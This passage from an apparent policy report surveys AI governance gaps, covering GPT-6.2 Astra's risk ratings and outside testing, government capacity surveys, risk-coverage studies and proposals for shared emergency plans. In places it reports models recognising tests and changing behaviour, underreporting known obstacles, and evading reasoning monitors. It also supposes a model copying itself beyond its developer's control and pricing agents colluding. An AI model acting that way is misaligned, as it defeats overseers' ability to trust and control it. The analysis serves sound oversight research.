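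Rost calls the companies' voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. But the difference in legal power is clear without the ratings. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a product off the market, while the British institute can only publish its findings or pass them on.

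Access also does not guarantee a reliable result. Rost notes that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour. This could mislead the company, the institute and the private evaluator in the same way.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra went through the system

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for customers' hardest projects, alongside a cheaper model called Sol. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Under its framework, OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target.

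OpenAI published its own risk assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the day it released the model. The assessment covers the three categories OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up its own development (self-improvement). OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High, the level below, for the other two. No model it had previously released to the public had reached High for self-improvement. In response, OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and went ahead with the release.

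OpenAI also reported some unwelcome results, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) picks out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's close reading of the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading the systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for disclosing the self-improvement rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI carried out the assessment, set the thresholds, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate.

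Outside testers had access to the model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timetable. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had 18 days to answer a fairly narrow question.

Testers at SecureBio, an outside assessor, found no sudden jump in the model's biological ability. OpenAI has two layers of protection, one in the model's own training and another in separate programs that screen its conversations. With the separate programs switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening that guards against biological misuse. Versions with both layers had refused these requests throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. It fixed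 the problem before release, although no law required it to.

AISI published its report on the model's cyber abilities on 1 December, two weeks after the release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute designed to be secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

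AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it measured what they are capable of, not what an ordinary customer could make them do. Nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The rise in ability is still hard to doubt, because another evaluator, Irregular, also found one using different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of Irregular's most difficult challenges.

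The British institute had consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks, when it built its harder tests. Constantin reports that the centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The findings therefore reached a body with a duty to deal with the problem, but neither the institute nor the centre could have withdrawn the model, which was already on sale.

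Nobody seems to have had the job of assessing GPT-6 Astra's wider social effects before its release. OpenAI does test for some harms to individual users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers answers to people under 18, health advice, and conversations with users in mental distress. But the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks do not include employment, education or politics. The framework also tracked a model's power to persuade people until April 2025, when OpenAI removed that category and left the matter to its other policies.

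The launch post advertised the new models as "a new standard for professional work", so their effect on professional jobs is an obvious question. SecureBio works on biology and had no reason to examine it. The AISI report was about cyberattacks. AISI also tested the alignment of OpenAI's models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, but those tests do not show whether employers will hire fewer people.

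Other bodies study such effects for AI as a whole. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that fall, but the study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. The conference also cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 school pupils, in which those who practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them the answers later scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than those who had not used AI.

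So somebody is responsible for assessing effects on employment and education, but not when a company is deciding whether to release a model. One model's effect on jobs would also be very difficult to study before release, because it depends on how many employers adopt the model, what competing models can do and how workers respond, none of which can be observed in a laboratory test. Central banks and universities may be better placed to measure the effect, provided they get data on how people use the models and somebody can act on the findings.

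### How much capacity do governments have?

The same World Internet Conference report, from November 2026, compared the preparations of 24 countries. Thirteen were high-income, eight were upper-middle-income, and three were poorer. Researchers looked for public evidence on 22 subjects, such as national safety research and incident reporting, and put each country into one of five tiers for each subject. They counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The evidence ran to the end of August 2026.

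| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Watching for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating agencies, with dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
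| Sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

High-income countries did better overall, but even they were weak on responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains. The report does not rank countries or give them total scores.

The figures probably make governments look better than they are in some respects, because the tiers measure whether an arrangement exists, not how well it works. For example, a country could reach the second tier for law and policy with one provincial regulation on AI and one official investigation of an AI product. The researchers also counted European Union rules separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single set of rules could raise three countries' scores. But they may have missed unpublished government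 work, and they say that a lack of evidence does not prove that an arrangement is missing.

The source also warrants some caution because most of the writing group came from Chinese research institutions, and contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, which develop AI themselves. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of the project's three leaders, and the group published its criteria, so other researchers can check the results.

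Across all 24 countries, the proportions imply that about 16 had stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, about ten for responding to an incident and learning from it, and about six for collecting reports of incidents and near misses. In the countries without stable arrangements for collecting reports, a hospital or bank that discovers a dangerous fault in an AI system may have no established official channel for warning others.

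## Which AI risks do the assessors cover, and which do they leave out?

To find out which AI risks go unexamined, researchers first need a list of risks to check against. Several of them use one from MIT, where Peter Slattery and colleagues combined 74 earlier frameworks. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the 1,725 risks in those frameworks fitted into 24 types. These form seven groups:

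- Discrimination and toxic content: unfair treatment, harmful material, and systems that work less well for some groups of people.
- Privacy and security: leaks of personal information, and weaknesses that let attackers into AI systems.
- Misinformation: false or misleading answers, and the loss of a shared sense of what is true.
- Malicious use: propaganda and surveillance, fraud, and weapons and cyberattacks.
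- Dependence on AI: trusting it too much, and losing control over one's own decisions.
- Society and the environment: concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human work, races between developers, failures of governance, and environmental harm.
- The systems themselves: goals that conflict with people's, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems, and interactions among several AI agents.

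Slattery's group gathered risks that somebody had already written about, so the list can help show that people are neglecting a known hazard, but it cannot reveal one that nobody has described.

### What governance documents mention

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive of laws, bills, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate how fully each document covered each of the 24 risks. According to CSET, they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* now covers more than 1,000 documents, from the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026.

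Security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliability, loss of privacy and lack of transparency appeared in the most documents, apart from governance failures, a category that has its own problems. The welfare of AI systems appeared in the fewest, followed by interactions among AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that lawmakers write more about risks that resemble something they already regulate. For instance, privacy law is decades old, but no country has a tradition of regulating how AI agents interact.

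The researchers tested the method on only six documents before using it to classify a thousand, and a systematic check of the results is still under way. Most of the thousand are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The researchers also found that the model tended to classify a document as covering a risk when the document only contained language about governance.

This last error makes one of the results unusable. The model rated governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, as one of the most widely covered risks. But a bill can set up an oversight committee without addressing the risk that the committee might fail, and the model often did not distinguish the two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that "we cannot use the conclusion" about this category.

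### Breadth and depth in American federal documents

In September 2026, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues published a closer study of part of the same archive, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk, they measured breadth, the share of all the documents that mention it, and depth, the share of those mentions that give it good coverage. Good coverage meant describing specific measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

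Security weaknesses in AI systems, for example, had the greatest breadth, as 332 of the 684 federal documents (49 per cent) mentioned them. Only 73 of those 332 described measures in any detail, which gives a depth of 22 per cent and amounts to about one in nine of all the documents.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
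| Unreliability | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 27% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
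| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 5% |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 2% | 0% |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0% | – |

The two measures can differ a great deal. Lawmakers often mention the race to build AI, perhaps because it helps them argue for bills about other things, but they seldom propose anything to slow it or make it safer. They mention discrimination much less often but deal with it more thoroughly when they do. The depth figures near the bottom of the table mean little because they are based on so few documents. The 11 per cent for AI agents, for example, represents a single document.

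The table leaves out fraud and weapons because the study's appendix prints each one's description under the other's name, apparently by mistake. One of these risks appears in 160 documents and the other in 112, but it is not certain which is which.

The study also gives every document equal weight, so a bill about training government buyers counts as much as a major executive order. It does not cover state laws, and it relies on ratings from the same model as the larger mapping.

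A risk that these documents leave out may still be governed, because the archive mostly excludes general laws, many of which apply to AI. A gas generator at a data centre has to meet air pollution limits even if the law never mentions AI, and an employer who uses software to choose staff has to obey discrimination law. It is just as easy to overestimate how well a risk is governed, because a bill with detailed protections counts as good coverage even if Congress never passes it.

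General law helps less with risks that have no older equivalent. Competition authorities can at least try to apply existing law to a company that dominates the AI market, but it is less clear which existing law covers a general loss of respect for human skill, or AI agents that interact in ways none of their owners planned.

### How the documents compare with experts' fears

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge the same 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. After three rounds, the researchers had estimates of how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

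The experts rated dangerous capabilities and the race between developers as the most severe risks, at 3.49 out of 5 each. The next three were weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further precautions. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance.

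Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The last three appear in only 21, 36 and 38 of the 684 federal documents. This is the most worrying mismatch in the data, because experts doubt that practical safeguards will be enough for these risks and federal lawmakers have hardly begun to discuss them in connection with AI.

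The percentages need a lot of caution because they average experts' beliefs, which nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, which is hardly comparable to a million deaths, so an expert who was thinking about money was judging a lower threshold than one who was thinking about lives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes in them could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the probabilities.

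The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

Hung and colleagues also compared sectors of the economy, using the same experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted each rating *v* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (*v* − 1) / 4, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector. For example, if experts gave health care a 5 for some risk and a fifth of the documents on that risk mentioned health care, the gap would be 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

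The researchers scored each sector by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. A second version of the score also accounted for depth.

Finance had the largest gap in breadth, and finance and health care had the largest gaps in breadth and depth combined. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 federal documents mentioned the sector. Public administration appeared in 392 documents and had one of the smallest gaps.

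These scores can only rank sectors, because almost every sector has a gap by this method. Nobody would expect every document about a risk to discuss banks, for example. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the American economy, mostly under general laws that the archive leaves out. Part of the ranking may therefore show where lawmakers thought they already had rules.

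### Scoring 21 laws, policies and declarations

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) covers a smaller and more varied set of 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit and several companies' frontier safety frameworks. Covi Franklin scored each document against 29 risks, giving 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with some means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

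Franklin then grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations of a document and a category. Franklin recorded nothing in 58 per cent of these combinations, a mention in 30 per cent, specific provisions in 10 per cent and provisions with enforcement in 2 per cent. Keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions had the highest average score, 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, 0.30.

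The companies' frameworks did best on the technical risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored 2.3 on control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. On economic risks, Anthropic scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind scored zero. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* attributes this to the companies' interests, since they need safe products to keep selling but have no reason to write rules about their own market power or the jobs their products might replace.

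That explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the companies wrote these frameworks specifically to deal with dangerous abilities. A narrow framework is a problem only if readers take it for a complete one or if nobody else covers the remaining risks. Franklin is concerned about both, and the low scores for economic risks across all 21 documents suggest that the second concern has some basis.

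The main weakness is that Franklin alone chose the documents, defined the risks and gave all the scores. Franklin published the scores with the passages they were based on, so readers can dispute any score, but a second scorer might well have disagreed about whether some passages were mentions or provisions.

The 58 per cent may also overstate how many cells are empty, because some of them may contain a brief mention. A score such as Anthropic's 0.3 on economic risks means that the framework did mention something in that category, but the published shares use only whole numbers, and Franklin probably rounded some of these low scores down to zero. The shares imply an average of 0.56, compared with 0.64 from the detailed scores, which is consistent with rounding down.

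Franklin's scoring still supports the MIT mapping's main point, that technical risks get more attention than economic and social ones. It is stronger evidence than the federal study, which reused the mapping's ratings.

Governments can also set up assessors without giving their findings any legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but that the law attached almost no consequences to those bodies' findings. It also found that nobody had complete information about AI incidents. These are gaps in how information is passed on, and the researchers think each government could close its own without waiting for an international agreement. They recorded what the bodies are supposed to do but did not check whether the bodies have the staff or money to do it.

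### What developers and outsiders test

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what people actually test, which laws and policies do not show. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, they compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them properly.

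Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The method probably produced much of this difference. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a study of bias would already include a bias test. But they included developers' release reports regardless of content, so a report that covered only coding and mathematics would have scored zero on all seven subjects. The scores also reflect how much detail a report gave, not how good the tests were.

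The trend over time does not have this problem, because it compares release reports with earlier ones. Developers evidently knew how to report on environmental impact and bias, and stopped doing so. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent ones.

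The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers to find out why. One company interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes are consistent with the decline in reporting.

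Outsiders can make up for some of this. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias by asking it questions. But they cannot find out how much electricity was used to train it, or what its data labellers earned, unless the developer tells them. Only 8 per cent of release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject.

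*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. The universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

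The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people use a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers matched. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. None dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

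Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and companies do not publish everything they study. The researchers also left out the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI release with their models, although some of these, such as OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, now cover health advice. The data end in March 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

Even so, if commercial incentives were the whole explanation, university researchers should have done better by much more than the difference between 4 and 6 per cent. Strauss and colleagues think university researchers are limited by a lack of data, because only the companies have records of how millions of people use their products. They propose giving approved researchers access to some of these records, with privacy protections, and shielding companies that share them from some lawsuits. Without such access, a university can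 test in an experiment whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it cannot easily find out how often patients follow it.

### Do AI safety and AI ethics examine different risks?

Researchers who study AI's dangers fall roughly into two communities. AI safety grew out of concern about losing control of very capable systems, and covers subjects such as deception and catastrophic misuse. AI ethics deals more with harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, and with who should be held responsible for them. Some people in AI ethics complain that talk of distant catastrophes takes money and attention away from present victims. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

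Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They counted terms from each field in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 per cent of the papers matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

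This method exaggerates the separation because it classifies authors by their papers. Co-authors share the score of each paper they write together, which pushes them towards the same category. Also, 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two closed groups.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86 per cent, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network. There is better evidence of a divide in the finding that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each field could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the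 labels were shuffled.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety publications and laboratories. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with what future systems might be able to do. Researchers in both fields worried about systems that people cannot understand, results that other researchers cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

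They also used a language model to classify how each paper dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, and only 59 papers as making a serious attempt to connect the two. The word "disengaged" makes this sound more hostile than it probably is. A paper on a narrow technical problem can get that label just because its topic gave no reason to discuss the other field.

These findings are compatible with Roytburg and Miller's, because two groups can worry about the same problem without working together or reading each other's papers. Their separation may be useful, since a regulator has better evidence when a fairness researcher and a safety researcher reach the same conclusion independently.

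Separating safety research from ethics research does more harm when a problem needs both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a company adds a filter to stop people from getting help with weapons, and the filter also blocks many innocent questions from people who write in a second language. A safety researcher might measure only how many harmful requests the filter stops, while an ethics researcher might look only at how unfairly it treats those users. The company needs both results to decide how strict the filter should be.

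### Groups of AI agents

Risks from interactions between AI agents are a newer subject. Agents might compete destructively, cooperate against people's interests, or pass an error along until many systems fail. Only nine of the 684 federal documents mentioned such risks, and one described measures against them. Franklin also found that agents that act in the world on their own did not fit any of the 29 risks on the list.

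Researchers have started to study multi-agent risks. Hung and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, and note that the law has not settled what agents' contracts mean or who is responsible when agents cause harm. The experts in the Delphi study agreed that several sectors were highly vulnerable. Lawmakers may take a long time to act even after they notice the problem, since some of the federal laws in the archive took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days.

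It is also unclear who would do the testing. Two shops might each use an agent to set prices, and the agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Each agent could pass every test run on it alone, because the problem appears only when the two interact. Neither developer has much reason to test them together.

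## How far does the comparison hold, and would more coordination help AI?

Most people who compare AI with earlier technologies want to recommend how to govern it, so they ask which arrangements worked and say less about which hazards the earlier assessors missed.

### What people have learned from older technologies

Andrew Maynard, who had counted the American government's spending on nanotechnology risks, thinks AI policy should follow nanotechnology's example and involve people outside the field. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, he and his co-author Dudley recall that nanotechnologists feared a backlash like the one against GM crops, so they sought out people who knew little about the science but could see what it might do to society. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) brought activists, teachers, researchers and officials together, and the 2003 Act committed the government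 to broad participation. Maynard and Dudley found AI policy much more closed. The White House was mainly consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

Their argument assumes that broad participation made nanotechnology safer. Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's risks, and his own research casts some doubt on that assumption. Campaigners, insurers and engineers all had a say in nanotechnology, yet hardly anyone studied the particles that people swallowed. Inviting more people to discuss a technology can identify more hazards without obliging anyone to study them.

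Gene splicing provides a stronger case for public participation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, responded when NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976. The mayor called a public hearing that same evening. A local review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, and scientists had to explain their planned experiments to people outside the field. The city's rules of February 1977 went further than the federal ones, adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Biotechnology companies still flourished there. But the board's authority ended at the city limits, and it examined laboratory research, which NIH was already examining. Residents made the assessment of that research more thorough, but they did not take up the subjects that Asilomar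 had left out.

Casiraghi (2023) is less hopeful about the older institutions, having found that the European Union's advisers on AI ethics shared several weaknesses with earlier bioethics councils, technology assessment offices and ethics research programmes. Bioethicists had come to rely on a short list of principles, which help people decide how to do something but seldom whether to do it at all. The European Commission's expert group on AI worked in much the same way. Its 2018 draft guidelines discussed "red lines", systems that developers should never build, but the group removed that discussion from the final version.

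Casiraghi also doubts that consulting the public changed much. The expert group let outsiders comment only on a checklist at the end of its guidelines, and the Commission could ignore their comments. Most of those who tried out the checklist were technology companies. In 1992, a Green member of the European Parliament had already written that many campaigners saw the Commission's biotechnology ethics advisers as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion".

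Leaving out the red lines resembles keeping human engineering off the agenda at Asilomar, since in both cases a group dropped a question that divided its members. But Casiraghi does not show that dropping such questions caused anyone to miss a hazard. The European Union later banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, so leaving a subject out of the advice did not keep it out of the law. The older ethics committee is also still working on AI. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's latest advice to the Commission, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, came out in November 2026.

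Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks the right model depends on what kind of AI people end up building:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency.
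- If it poses little risk, private groups could set the standards, as they do for the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, trusted public bodies could help researchers agree on rules, as they did for gene splicing.

Vermeer uses the history of encryption as a warning about the last case. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but determined users abroad obtained it anyway. The rules also encouraged engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into their standards, and specialists were still finding security holes linked to those options in 2023.

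Vermeer sensibly avoids treating AI as a single thing. But the report is about controlling technologies, and a method that controls one danger well can still fail to find others. Vermeer considers Asilomar a success partly because the scientists kept to technical questions on which they could agree. That restriction also left human engineering and weapons unexamined. Vermeer even classes early genetic engineering as having no military use, because biological weapons are treated as a separate technology that international law prohibits. The organisers of Asilomar seem to have relied on this prohibition too, although it failed.

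A later example in the report is more useful for studying gaps. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos. His work breached Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it but had not stopped it. This was a gap in hand-over, because they had no clear duty to tell anyone who could act.

### Four differences between AI and the older technologies

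A few developers hold the most capable AI systems and most of the evidence about them. Early gene splicing was different, because university scientists did the work and published it. Nanotechnology is a closer match, since its manufacturers knew what they were making and mostly did not tell regulators. This concentration of evidence makes gaps in research more likely, especially on harms that appear once people are using a product, because only the developers have records of that use. However, governments at least know which companies to ask about the most capable models, whereas officials who wanted information about nanomaterials had to find the manufacturers first.

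Some developers publish their model's weights, the files needed to run it. Outsiders can then test the model without permission, but nobody can recall it if they find a problem. Vermeer makes a similar point about encryption, which governments found much harder to control than uranium because people could copy it.

Assessors can also test a finished model directly, so they are less likely to miss dangers that come from the model's own abilities. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks, whereas toxicologists may have to wait decades to learn whether a fibre causes cancer.

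Direct testing is much less useful for assessing harms that depend on how people respond, such as lost jobs or emotional dependence. It could also draw attention away from them, because AI evaluators may prefer questions they can answer before a release date, much as nanotechnology researchers favoured research on the lungs.

One AI system can have uses in almost every part of the economy, which makes it more likely that no institution is responsible for some of them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* offers a good precedent in the polygraph, or lie detector. An American judge refused to admit a polygraph result at a murder trial in 1922, and the case led to a rule that scientific evidence must come from generally accepted methods. The rule applied only in court, and by 1983 organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year to job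 applicants, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress banned most private employers from doing this in 1988, 66 years after the trial.

The same essay describes a similar problem with facial recognition. A federal agency tested nearly 200 programs and found that almost all were far less accurate for some groups than for others. False matches were about a hundred times more common for men from West Africa than for men from Eastern Europe. Police forces could still buy such programs without meeting any national standard, and some arrested the wrong person. In this case an agency did study the hazard, but it had no power over the buyers.

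A technology with many uses also has many potential assessors. If hospitals and banks use the same model, a hospital regulator might discover a fault that matters to banks. Gaps in assessment would be less likely if regulators exchanged reports, but few of the countries that the World Internet Conference studied have a stable system for reporting AI incidents.

Finally, companies replace their models within months, which makes gaps in time more likely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies driving the fast pace of releases, but the difference in speed is real. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after its predecessor, far less time than OTA needed for a typical study. By the time assessors finish a careful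 study of how a model affects schools, the schools may be using a different one.

Rapid replacement also has an advantage, because assessors can test each new model for dangers that nobody checked for in the last one. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can also correct it for every customer at once, whereas nobody can recall pollen that has blown into the next field. But assessors can use these opportunities only if someone keeps track of what they haven't tested.

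### Sharing emergency plans

Most AI companies' safety frameworks explain how they will prevent harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments have done far less to prepare for those precautions failing. Each company has its own warning thresholds, but none knows what the others would do in an emergency. Some emergencies would also involve several fields at once, such as a cyberattack that might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems.

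According to Mengesha, companies neglect this work because they would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments that simulated efforts to prevent a climate disaster, players contributed too little when they did not know where the danger point was, even though they all preferred to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing membership would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud computing providers, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. The panel would use exercises and real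 incidents to improve the scenarios.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control. The developer might plan to ask the cloud provider to switch those computers off, while the provider might plan to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they would leave the model running. The registry could reveal this conflict before an emergency.

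Other fields already do some of this. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for describing accidents. But these systems developed over decades, often after disasters. Mengesha thinks AI companies and governments need to learn faster than that, and that AI incidents will be harder to sort into clear categories.

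Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. Organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out, and officials might mistake a full set of plans for readiness. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, while officials could press it to add ones that extended their own powers. To make companies take the plans seriously, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing, and making companies forfeit a deposit if they fail to act as promised.

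Nobody has tried the registry yet. It seems best suited to sudden events, because a plan needs a clear starting point. Mengesha mentions gradual psychological harm to vulnerable users, but it would be hard to say when such harm becomes an emergency. The registry would also have no plan for hazards that the panel did not think of.

### What government institutes could share

The British and American AI institutes have the best access to leading companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks what they should share with the other members of the international network. For each kind of information, Thurnherr considers whether it includes company secrets and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or catch up with the leading developers.

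| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
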